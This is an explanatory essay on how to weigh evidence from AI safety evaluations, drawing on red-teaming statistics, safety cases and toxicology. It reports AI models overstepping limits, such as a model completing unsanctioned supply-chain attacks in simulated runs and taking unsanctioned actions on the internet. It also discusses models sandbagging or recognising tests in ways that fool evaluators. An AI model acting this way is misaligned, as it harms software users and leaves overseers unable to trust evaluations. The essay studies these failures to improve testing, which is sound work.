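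Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of similar events, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people use) in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. If Astra and Sol had equal numbers of runs, the percentages imply at least 48 runs each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Even with so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1 percent of the time.

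The rates depend heavily on the set-up. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, and Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The software company MindStudio reports that Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs in one version of the test, but in only 2 of 500 after AISI reworded the rules to exclude this more clearly. The models may also have behaved differently because they noticed that the environment was simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results.

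In both AISI results, the rate of completed attacks is the probability that a model tries an attack unasked, multiplied by the probability that it succeeds when it tries. Astra might have tried in 30 percent of runs and almost always succeeded, or tried in every run and succeeded in 29.2 percent. A criminal would ask for the attack, so only the second probability matters for misuse. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, but it may never have tried, so its result is weak evidence that it couldn't carry one out.

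### When two rates can be compared

Red teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in eliciting bad behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each test measures its quantity accurately.

Published comparisons often break the first condition. In one study they examine, a new attack method had a success rate of 89 percent and an older one 31 percent. But the new method counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a request was harmful, while the older one had only one response per request. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the comparison didn't establish that the new method was better.

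The second condition fails when the test requests don't match the harm they are supposed to represent. In another study, a set of 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten of the requests were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly did.

Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, can also make two equally vulnerable models appear different. Suppose both models give harmful answers half the time. For one, the judge catches 90 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30 percent of harmless ones. For the other, the figures are 76 and 16 percent. The judge is right about 80 percent of the answers from each model, but the measured success rates are 60 and 46 percent. When the true rate is low, most of the measured successes can be false alarms.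 If 1 percent of answers are harmful and the judge flags 5 percent of harmless ones, the measured rate will be around 6 percent.

The published rates for Sol and Astra show why the choice of test matters. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports how often AISI found Sol trying to cheat, defined as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve its goal. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives counts from OpenAI's simulation of ordinary deployment.

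| Test | What it counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking evaluations | Attempts to cheat | 12.6% | not given |
| AISI's July runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions on the real internet | 1 of 35 | not tested |
| AISI's simulation | Completed supply-chain attacks | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's simulated deployment | Serious flags in 54,218 tasks | 73 | 34 |

Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulation but better in OpenAI's. OpenAI describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Both findings can be correct. OpenAI's rate is more relevant to an office that uses Astra for routine work, while AISI's is more relevant to an agent given a very hard hacking task and no filters.

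Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, who has a more worrying explanation. He suspects that Astra's near-zero rates on some tests come from "papering over specific problems". If OpenAI trained away the particular misbehaviours its tests look for, a low rate on those tests would be weak evidence about misbehaviour in new situations. AISI's result is consistent with this suspicion but doesn't prove it, because its test was also much more provocative.

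### Extrapolating from a small test to deployment

A test may contain 1,000 queries, while a widely used model receives billions a day. Kaur's calculations showed that a few hundred prompts without a failure provide almost no information about very rare behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from each query.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" estimates the probability that a query will produce a harmful response, rather than checking whether one response is harmful. Many queries that the model nearly always refuses have a small probability above zero. The paper then extrapolates how the highest probability among the queries grows as the number of queries increases. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maximums such as record floods, suggests that every tenfold increase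 in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. The paper estimates this factor from the ten riskiest queries in the test.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful response, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −6 and −4, so the tenfold increase in queries multiplied the exponent by two-thirds. If that pattern continued, the exponent for the riskiest of 10,000 queries would be −2.67, or a probability of 0.2 percent. The probability would be 1.7 percent for 100,000 queries and 6.5 percent for a million. Checking one response to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no harmful responses.

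Jones and colleagues mostly tested their forecasts on whether Claude models would give instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query would elicit such instructions among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

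A tenfold error is tolerable if the forecast is one in a billion and the developer's limit is one in a million, but not if the forecast is close to the limit. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, because this takes little compute. In a smaller experiment that checked for useful instructions anywhere in the response, forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed one-half were correct 75 percent of the time.

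The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries and that users don't adapt to the model's replies. Determined attackers do adapt, so the forecasts are more trustworthy for accidental harm among ordinary users than for deliberate misuse. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They think the pattern would continue, but checking it at that scale would be too expensive.

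### Selective reporting

People publish striking successes more readily than failed attempts. This can make the success rate look much higher than it is, although a reproduced success is still real. Suppose 50 teams each give a model 20 attempts at a task on which its true success rate is 0.1 percent. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one team succeeds. That team could truthfully report 1 success in 20, or 5 percent, while the other teams publish nothing.

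For a reader deciding between true success rates of 5 and 0.1 percent, the likelihood ratio depends on whether the reader picked the team in advance. If so, at least one success by that team would be about 32 times as likely at the higher rate. If the reader hears only that one of the 50 teams succeeded, the ratio is about 1.6. Since outsiders seldom know how many teams tried, they should treat an isolated success as strong evidence that the capability exists but weak evidence that it is reliable.

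Selection also affects the 10-in-122 rate. AISI counted those runs because a security alert had revealed a problem, so the rate comes from an evaluation already known to contain an incident. The rate across all of AISI's evaluations is probably lower, unless similar behaviour went unnoticed in many of them. AISI is auditing past evaluations to check for this. The later simulation avoids part of this problem because AISI designed it before seeing Astra's results. However, AISI chose the scenario because models had misbehaved in similar ones.

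Searching the full record gives a better denominator. After four incidents in its own evaluations, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is useful evidence that Anthropic hadn't disclosed only the most visible cases, though the review relied on Claude to recognise misbehaviour by Claude models. But four in 9.2 million isn't the probability that a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, because a transcript can contain a web address even if the model couldn't reach the internet, and many of the models that could may have had an easy task and no reason to break the rules.

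## Combining results from many related evaluations

Developers usually run a suite of dangerous capability tests, and how much more convincing ten negative results are than one depends on whether the results are independent. If they are, evaluators can multiply the ten likelihood ratios together. Results are independent if a miss by one test doesn't make a miss by another more likely among models with the capability, and false positives are likewise unrelated among models without it. Tests in one suite seldom meet this condition, because the same team often designs them, runs them with the same software and grades them in the same way.

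### How much benchmark scores have in common

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Researchers measure this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reported that three such sums, called components, accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in standard benchmark scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reported a similar figure with five components and 32 benchmarks.

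Later analyses focus on the first component, which looks like general capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that this component accounts for about half of the variation in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, finds that it accounts for 79.4 percent of the variation across twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, finds 90 percent across five benchmarks and 19 models.

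Part of this is progress over time. Recent models are better than early ones at nearly everything, so a sample spanning several years shows high correlations even if the skills have little to do with each other. Zhu found that release date explains about half of the variation in the leading factor. Among models released from September 2024 onwards, Krakauer's first component accounted for only 64 percent of the variation, but there were just four such models.

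Epoch AI offers two explanations for the pattern. One underlying ability may make a model better at everything, or developers may be training many unrelated skills at once because customers want them all. If there is one ability, a negative result in virology is some evidence about how the model would do on chemistry tests that nobody has run. If the skills are separate, a developer could raise one sharply while the others stay low. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for separate skills in a smaller second component, which was high for models that were good at computer tasks but weak at vision and maths. Most of these were Claude models, and Anthropic had concentrated on coding.

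These studies mostly cover academic knowledge, coding and office work, so the shares could differ for dangerous capability tests. Reflection AI's Beam ranked much higher on virology questions than on designing DNA fragments, which suggests a single factor would miss a lot.

### Correlated scores and correlated errors

High correlations between benchmarks don't show that their errors are correlated. Ten thermometers in one room will rise and fall together because they measure the same temperature. Averaging their readings reduces the random errors that are independent between thermometers, but not an error they all share, such as the extra heat from hanging above a radiator.

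Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, or 0.79 within a category such as maths and 0.68 across categories. Most of that correlation comes from real differences between models, so putting 0.73 into the design effect formula for correlated prompts doesn't justify concluding that ten benchmarks are worth about 1.3 independent ones. The formula needs the correlation between errors among equally capable models, which the published figures don't include.

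The general factor can still cause false positives on many tests at once. A model with enough broad knowledge to score high on all ten tests will test positive on all of them, even if it cannot guide a novice through laboratory work.

Evaluations that share an elicitation setup can all give false negatives for the same reason. A token limit too low for AISI's simulated network attack would also produce negative results on nine other attacks that need as many tokens. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that agent runs launched together may share infrastructure, so even a brief technical problem can affect many results.

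Evaluators may also share blind spots. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming. Treating the papers as independent would make scheming look very unlikely, but their reviewers may all have the same biases. Using AI graders from different companies may not help much. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites 2025 research which found that larger, more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when they come from different providers.

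Sandbagging could cause the same problem, since a model that recognises one test may recognise all ten.

### Ten tests that can fail together

As an invented example, suppose each of ten tests misses a real capability half the time and never gives a false positive. If the misses are independent, a capable model tests negative on all ten with probability 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. A model without the capability always tests negative on all ten, so the likelihood ratio is also 1 in 1,024.

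Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some common fault, such as a broken tool, makes all ten tests miss the capability. Each test still misses it half the time overall, which means that without the fault each misses it 44 percent of the time. With n tests, the likelihood ratio of a full set of negatives is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.444^n

This can't fall below 0.1, however many tests the evaluators add.

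| Negative tests | Likelihood ratio if misses are independent | Likelihood ratio with a common fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.10 |

If evaluators start with a 30 percent probability that the model is capable, ten independent negative results lower it to about 0.04 percent. With the common fault, ten negative results lower it only to 4.1 percent, about a hundred times as high, and the last five contribute almost nothing to the reduction.

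An eleventh test of the same kind would leave the probability at 4.1 percent. A test that also misses the capability half the time, but doesn't have the fault, would cut it to 2.1 percent. Even a new kind of test that misses the capability 80 percent of the time would reduce the odds by a fifth, a larger reduction than a thousand more tests of the old kind could achieve.

Evaluators could also test for the fault directly, which is probably a better use of a week than writing more questions. A positive control, such as a password-locked model, would reveal a broken tool, though not sandbagging. If such checks reduced the chance of a shared fault from 10 percent to 1 percent, the same ten negatives would lower the probability that the model has the capability to about 0.4 percent.

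Reliability engineers have long used this kind of calculation for backup systems that can fail together. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies it to AI systems that audit other AI systems, and warns that reviewers with nothing in common can still miss the same hard cases. A new kind of test is therefore rarely as independent as the example assumes.

Positive results can share a fault too. Suppose ten tests detect every capable model but also give a positive result for half of incapable ones. If the false positives are independent, ten positives multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise a 30 percent probability to 99.8 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten tests reward the same textbook knowledge and an incapable model has it, ten positives multiply the odds by at most 10 and raise the probability to at most 81 percent. Beam's scores above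 the expert reference on four SecureBio knowledge tests are therefore much weaker evidence that it could guide a novice than four independent results would be.

### Rules for combining results

The strictest rule clears a model only if every test is negative. It makes sense when missing a danger is much worse than an unnecessary delay, but it can hold back many harmless models. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten tests each detect half of capable models and wrongly flag 5 percent of incapable ones. If the errors are independent, the rule holds back 40 percent of incapable models. If every test flags the same incapable models, it holds back only 5 percent.

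The rule also treats one positive in ten the same as ten in ten. Evaluators could count the positives instead. With these figures and independent errors, one positive divides the odds that the model is capable by about 32, because a capable model would be expected to produce about five. Two positives divide the odds by 1.7, and three multiply them by 11.

Counting positive results works well when the tests are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated. It is badly misleading when the only positive is a reproducible break-in to a network, because that result alone settles whether the model can break into that network. Counting also overstates the evidence from three question sets that test the same knowledge.

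A hierarchical statistical model can give tests different weights. Researchers treat each score as a combination of the AI model's general ability, its ability in one field, the difficulty of the test and the effect of the set-up, and estimate all of these together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a related approach, in which an AI model's size helps predict its underlying capabilities and an S-shaped curve converts those capabilities into scores. The paper argues that researchers can test statistical models of this general type against the data, unlike principal component analysis.

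Using several factors is often better than combining everything into one index. Zhu predicted scores on a held-out benchmark more accurately from three factors than from one when using the statistical methods that fitted best, but the advantage was modest and reversed with another family of methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind Epoch AI's index, says that one number can't fully describe a model's capabilities. Epoch AI now also publishes indices for particular domains, including cyber. A cyber index is a more sensible starting point for judging the risk of hacking than a measure of general capability.

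Statistical models can't correct for a fault that never varies. If every test has the same low token limit, all the scores fall, and the data look as they would if the AI models were less able. Evaluators therefore have to vary the set-up deliberately, for example by repeating some tests with a higher token limit or different graders.

### Putting probabilities on a safety case

A structured safety argument can combine evidence that has no common scale, such as a benchmark score, an expert's judgement and a monitoring plan. The developer breaks the conclusion into smaller claims and says what evidence supports each one. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried assigning probabilities to part of an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable cyber risk.

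Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. The examined part of the safety case therefore relies on the developer noticing a new kind of AI-enabled attack and taking the model offline within seven days. It depends on three claims: monitoring will detect the attack within a day, staff will update the safety case within five days, and the developer will then shut the model down within a day. Four further claims concern the quality of the evidence and reasoning.

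Barrett and colleagues gave the seven claims illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying them gives an overall confidence of 0.17. A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each claim and subtracts the total from 1. Here the doubts add up to 1.5, so the method gives no assurance. To reach 95 percent confidence by either method, the developer would need to be about 99.3 percent sure of each claim, and these seven claims are only a fragment of a full safety case.

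They criticise the assumption that the claims are independent, since the same team and budget may lie behind several of them. The safety argument needs every claim to be true, so if the claims tend to be true or false together, multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance that the argument holds. With redundant tests, as in the ten-test example, a single positive is enough to reveal the capability. If the tests tend to miss it together, multiplying their probabilities of missing it makes the negative results look too reassuring.

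The chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the claims' separate chances of being false, whether or not the claims are independent. Subtracting that sum from 100 percent therefore gives a lower limit on the probability that all the claims are true. The upper limit is the probability of the least certain claim. For the illustrative figures, the range is 0 to 60 percent, which is far too wide to support a decision about release. If every claim had a probability of 99.3 percent, the range would be only 95 to 99.3 percent.

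The calculation is more useful for deciding what to work on. Raising the probability that monitoring works from 0.6 to 0.85 would raise the overall figure from 0.17 to 0.25, while raising the probability of a prompt shutdown from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise it only to 0.20. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough argument can score lower than a careless one, because each extra claim adds some doubt.

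They also propose estimating the probabilities with language models instead of a panel of experts, so that outsiders can reproduce the results. This would make the estimates more transparent, but agreement among the models would be weak evidence if they make the same mistakes.

### Arguments with two legs

Engineers who assess safety-critical software sometimes support one claim with two different arguments, called legs. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out how much the second leg adds. The claim they analyzed was that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg was a long series of tests without a failure, and the other was a formal check that the software matched its specification.

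Each leg depends on an assumption. The formal check is worthless without a correct specification, and the tests are worthless without a correct oracle, the method for telling whether an output is correct. People who misunderstand what the system should do may get both the specification and the oracle wrong.

In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 about the claim, and both together leave 0.045. The second leg is well worth having, but it reduces the doubt by less than multiplying the two doubts would suggest, which gives 0.014.

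Another example shows how much the remaining doubt depends on the shared assumption. The specification has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the two legs together leave a doubt of 0.00022. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, the same test results and formal check leave a doubt of 0.098, more than 400 times as much.

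Good results can reduce confidence. Under one set of Littlewood and Wright's assumptions, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered confidence in the claim from 99.6 to 66.8 percent. So many passes raised the probability of a faulty oracle (the means of judging whether a test passed) from 0.6 to 47 percent, and a faulty oracle made a faulty specification and an unreliable system more likely. In another case, adding a successful formal check to the tests reduced confidence from 99.96 to 96.7 percent.

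They chose the figures by searching for such reversals and don't claim that real experts hold beliefs like these. They also assumed that a faulty oracle never reports a failure, which makes a record with no failures more suspicious. Still, a long run of negative results should make AI evaluators somewhat more suspicious of their own set-up. In the ten-test example, ten negatives raise the probability of the common fault from 10 to about 14 percent. They also lower the probability that the model is capable, because an incapable model always gives ten negatives.

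Evidence used to support an AI evaluation should therefore rest on different assumptions from the evaluation itself. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly recommends that researchers favour alignment techniques whose failures are uncorrelated with those of leading methods. A second set of virology questions from the same authors provides weak support. A trial with people provides stronger support because it is likely to go wrong for other reasons, such as having too few participants or participants who use the model badly.

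### When results conflict

Different kinds of test sometimes give conflicting results. The leading models of 2025 beat most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but novices who used such models completed Active Site's core laboratory tasks no more often than other novices. These two tests, like the uplift trials, measure different things, so averaging their results might misleadingly suggest that the models were moderately dangerous.

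It is better to ask which explanations fit both results. Suppose a model either helps nobody much, helps only trained people, or helps both trained people and novices. The figures in the table are invented.

| Who the model helps | Probability before | Chance of a high question score | Chance that a novice trial finds no effect | Probability after both results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody much | 40% | 30% | 95% | 23% |
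| Only trained people | 30% | 95% | 95% | 54% |
| Trained people and novices | 30% | 95% | 40% | 23% |

Together, the two results make it much more likely that the model helps only trained people, because that explanation predicts both. The 40 percent in the last row allows for a trial too small to detect a real effect reliably. A larger trial would lower that figure, and the probability of the last explanation would fall further.

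Someone worried about trained attackers should therefore raise their estimate after seeing both results, and someone worried only about novices should lower it slightly. A laboratory trial with trained biologists would reduce the remaining uncertainty most. More virology questions would probably repeat the errors of the first set, and another trial with novices can't distinguish a model that helps only trained people from one that helps nobody.

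## Negative findings in toxicology and drug safety testing

Long before anyone evaluated AI models, toxicologists and drug regulators had to decide how much weight to give a test that finds no harm. For decades they took too much reassurance from small studies, then changed their methods. AI evaluators could copy some of these changes, but others depend on facts about chemicals and animals that have no counterpart in AI.

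### Proof of hazard and proof of safety

In 1985 the biostatistician Irwin Bross published "Why Proof of Safety Is Much More Difficult than Proof of Hazard", and Steven Millard discussed the same contrast in the same journal two years later. To prove a hazard, a researcher has to show that exposed animals do worse than unexposed ones by more than chance can easily explain. Proving safety in the same sense would require showing no difference at all, which no finite study can do. A study can at most show that the difference is smaller than some stated amount, and showing that it is below a small amount takes a lot of data.

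Most toxicology studies use a test designed to show that a substance is hazardous. The null hypothesis is that the substance has no effect, and it stands unless the data contradict it. Hothorn (2014) objects in *Statistical evaluation of toxicological bioassays* that this controls the less important error. The test limits false alarms to 5 percent, but the chance of missing a real hazard rises as the number of animals falls.

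Clinical trials had the same weakness. *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size* (1978) re-examined 71 trials that had reported no benefit from a treatment. Fifty of them had more than a 10 percent chance of missing a 50 percent improvement. Official wording could also hide the problem. Mayo (1985) discusses a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) committee that reviewed oral contraceptives in the 1960s, and asks what the double negative "no proof of unsafety" was supposed to mean.

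One response is to reverse the null hypothesis, so that the substance counts as harmful until the data show otherwise. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this in 2010 for waste water that factories and treatment works discharge into rivers. According to EPA's training course *Module 6* (2024), the traditional test assumed that the waste water was not toxic. The newer test assumes that it has an unacceptable effect, often defined as organisms in the waste water doing less than 75 percent as well as those in clean water. The discharger passes only if the data rule this out.

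Suppose a sample of waste water really reduces the growth of test organisms by 10 percent, and two laboratories both measure exactly that. One has a standard error of 12 percentage points and the other, with more replicates, has 4. Using one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, they reach these verdicts:

| Standard error | Traditional test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | No toxicity found | Fails, because growth could be as low as 70% |
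| 4 points | Toxic | Passes, because growth is probably at least 83% |

Sloppy laboratory work helps the discharger under the traditional test, but the reversed test gives it a reason to pay for careful work. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects*, which is about genetically modified crops, gives this as the main advantage of the reversal, since people who want to demonstrate safety have to run well-replicated experiments. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has made the same change for pesticides and bees. Under its *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* (2023), field studies start from the assumption that the pesticide does harm, because earlier and cheaper tests have failed to rule it out.

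This approach produces more false alarms, as *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST) Increases the Risk of False Permit Violations* argues. In the example, the noisy laboratory fails a sample whose effect is tolerable. EPA responds partly by adjusting the error rates. Its *NPDES Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) recommends separate limits on false negatives for different test methods.

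Correcting for multiple tests also has opposite effects under the two approaches. When an AI succeeds in none of its trials, a Bonferroni correction raises the upper bound on its success rate, which makes the estimate more cautious. When the null hypothesis is that a chemical is harmless, the correction makes a real hazard harder to detect. Hothorn criticises the toxicologists' standard test for this effect.

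Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test for an absent capability already has the reversed form, because it starts by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above a threshold. A developer that adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a capability follows the same logic without the statistics. But the reversed test only encourages collecting more data, and 3,000 attempts with a bad prompt could satisfy it even if the model has the capability.

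### Fifty rodents, or 24,000

The standard rodent cancer test gives a chemical at several doses to groups of about 50 animals of each sex for most of their lives. If no animal in a group of 50 develops a tumour, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the true rate is 5.8 percent. A chemical that caused cancer at that rate in people would cause 58,000 cases per million.

The usual comparison with untreated animals is even less sensitive. If none of 50 untreated animals has a tumour, at least 5 of 50 treated animals must have one for the difference to be statistically significant on a one-sided test. A chemical that causes tumours in 6 percent of animals would reach that number in only 18 percent of studies. It would have to cause tumours in about 13 percent of animals to have an 80 percent chance of being detected.

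A review for the UK's Food Standards Agency describes an experiment in which the US National Center for Toxicological Research fed a known carcinogen, 2-acetylaminofluorene, to 24,192 mice in 81 treatment groups. It aimed to estimate the dose that raises the tumour rate by 1 percentage point, while ordinary studies could detect increases of 4 to 6 points at best. Liver tumours rose almost in a straight line with the dose, while bladder tumours became rare at low doses.

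Even a test on 24,192 mice didn't settle what happens at low doses. A Society of Toxicology task force reanalysed the data with a different statistical model and concluded that the chemical had no effect on bladder tumours below 60 parts per million. Another reanalysis concluded that the pattern below that level was uncertain. A later review plotted the same bladder results in two ways, and only one plot seemed to show a safe threshold. Researchers later tested a different carcinogen on 40,800 rainbow trout and could measure an excess of about two liver tumours per 10,000 fish. The default straight-line method overstated the low-dose risk in that study by a factor of 500 to 1,500, compared with the curves that fitted the data.

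Large samples are much cheaper for some AI tests than for animal studies. At the roughly $10 a run that AISI paid for its largest token budget, 24,192 attempts at hacking tasks would cost about $242,000. But the mice were separate animals, while that many attempts by one model at a few dozen tasks are strongly correlated. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which a mouse can't do.

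Toxicologists partly make up for small groups of animals by using very high doses, up to the most the animals can tolerate. This raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. According to Ames, Swirsky Gold and Shigenaga, more than half of all chemicals tested this way test positive as carcinogens, including 49 percent of those that don't cause mutations. They think the high dose itself is a likely cause, because it makes cells divide constantly, which gives tumours more chances to start. If many of these chemicals are harmless at ordinary doses, a positive result is weak evidence of danger.

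Heavy elicitation is the nearest equivalent in AI to high-dose testing. Fine-tuning a model on specialist data makes evaluators less likely to miss a capability, but it can also give the model a capability it didn't have. Evaluators therefore also need results at the level of effort real attackers could manage, just as toxicologists need results at doses closer to what people eat.

### From no-effect levels to benchmark doses

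For a long time regulators summarised an animal study by its no-effect level, the highest dose at which the treated animals didn't differ significantly from the untreated ones. They divided this by safety factors to get an acceptable human dose. A small study tends to produce a higher acceptable dose under this method, because it misses effects at doses where a large one would find them.

Kenny Crump proposed an alternative in 1984, the benchmark dose. A toxicologist using it goes through four steps:

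1. Choose a level of harm in advance, such as tumours in an extra 10 percent of animals.
2. Fit a curve to the results at every dose.
3. Read off the dose at which the curve reaches the chosen level of harm.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for that dose and use its lower end.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose untreated animals never get tumours, and each milligram of a chemical causes tumours in another 0.2 percent of animals, so the true dose for a 10 percent tumour rate is 50 mg. Three laboratories test doses of 10, 30 and 100 mg with groups of different sizes, and get results as close to the true rates as the group sizes allow.

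| Animals per group | Tumours at 10, 30 and 100 mg | No-effect level | Lower limit of the benchmark dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 1, 2 | 100 mg | 23 mg |
| 50 | 1, 3, 10 | 30 mg | 35 mg |
| 500 | 10, 30, 100 | below 10 mg | 44 mg |

The no-effect level from the smallest study is a dose that gives one animal in five a tumour. Larger studies give lower no-effect levels, so a manufacturer that pays for more animals gets a stricter limit. With the benchmark dose, a smaller study instead gives a lower, more cautious figure. The UK Committee on Toxicity's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* notes that the benchmark dose also uses the full range of the data and quantifies the uncertainty. EFSA's 2022 guidance recommends fitting several curves and averaging them by Bayesian methods, so that the result depends less on the choice of any one curve.

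An AI report that gives only a pass or fail result on a hard task resembles the no-effect level. AISI's measure of the task length a model can complete 80 percent of the time is much closer to a benchmark dose, because it fixes a success rate and uses a curve to find the matching task length. Evaluators could do the same with token budgets, hours of expert help or numbers of attempts. They would choose a worrying success rate, estimate how much of the resource a model needs to reach it, and report the low end of the interval around that estimate.

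The dose-response curve is harder to trust in AI, though. In the rodent test, the chemical stays the same and the dose is a physical quantity. Changing an AI model's tools can take it from near-total failure to near-total success on a task, which shifts the whole curve even if the number of tokens stays the same. People also don't usually look for the most damaging dose of a food additive, while an attacker will spend as much as the attack requires, up to a budget that the evaluators have to guess.

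### Showing that the test could have found something

A negative trial may mean that a drug is harmless or that the trial could not have detected harm. Senn (1993) described this problem in trials meant to show that a new drug works as well as an established one. If such a trial finds a difference, it could clearly detect one, but it hasn't shown that the drugs are equivalent. A finding of no difference doesn't prove that the trial could have detected one, since the result would be the same if patients had forgotten to take their drugs.

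The usual remedy is a positive control, an extra group that gets something with a known effect. If the trial detects that effect, finding nothing in the other group is stronger evidence that there is no effect to find. The international drug guideline ICH E10, adopted in 2000, calls a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one "assay sensitivity".

Heart-rhythm studies under a later guideline, ICH E14, are an example of this. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, part of the heart's electrical cycle, which can occasionally lead to a fatal rhythm. Volunteers take the new drug at ordinary and high doses, a placebo, and a positive control, usually the antibiotic moxifloxacin, which lengthens the interval by a small, well-known amount. The study has to detect an effect of about 5 milliseconds from the positive control. For the result to count as negative, the upper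 confidence limit on the new drug's effect has to fall below 10 milliseconds at every time point. If the study doesn't detect the positive control's effect, a negative result for the new drug is unreliable.

A strong poison would be a poor positive control because even a bad study would detect it. Hothorn quotes a guideline for gene mutation tests under which the control should have a "weak or moderate" effect. Positive controls also provide a scale for judging the size of an effect. In data that Hothorn reanalysed, 50 mg/kg of hydroquinone produced a statistically significant rise of at least 67 percent in a marker of genetic damage. But the comparison with a known mutagen established only that the marker reached at least 17 percent of the level the mutagen produced. Hothorn suggests calling that result significant but not biologically relevant, though he adds that it is hard to decide without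 a threshold set in advance.

AI evaluators can copy most of this. For a positive control, they could use an older model with a known success rate, such as 10 percent, since a model that solves everything would reveal only the most serious faults in the tools. An uplift trial could add a third group who get an experienced tutor instead of a chatbot. If the tutored group did no better than people with only the internet, the tasks or the time limit probably kept the trial from detecting any benefit from AI.

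However, no positive control would reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. Drug trials don't have this problem, because moxifloxacin, the positive control, is tested in the same people as the new drug, and neither drug can underperform on purpose.

### Stating a margin and excluding it

In *Rethinking Statistical Approaches to Evaluating Drug Safety* (2007), Liu proposed using the reversed null hypothesis for drugs. Before the trial, the sponsor names the largest tolerable increase in risk. It can claim safety only if the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval falls below that margin. Liu used an illustrative margin of 1.5, a 50 percent increase in risk.

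Liu applied the method to rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that a 2007 analysis had linked to a 43 percent higher risk of heart attack. Interim results from a later trial of about 4,000 patients excluded a 50 percent increase in deaths but didn't exclude one in heart attacks or heart failure, so the trial supported a claim of safety only for deaths. Liu's abstract overstates the method by saying it can prove excessive risk, because an upper limit above 1.5 shows only that the data haven't excluded such a risk.

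A drug can also pass the margin test when the ordinary test would raise concern about it. In a study of painkillers and heart attacks that Liu discusses, the increase for naproxen was on the edge of statistical significance, but its upper limit was below 1.5. Both findings can be true, since the drug may add a small risk that is well within the margin. European rules for genetically modified crops therefore use both kinds of test, as *Comparative safety assessment of genetically modified crops* describes. For an AI model, the ordinary test would check whether it is better than the last model, and the margin test would check whether it could be good enough to matter.

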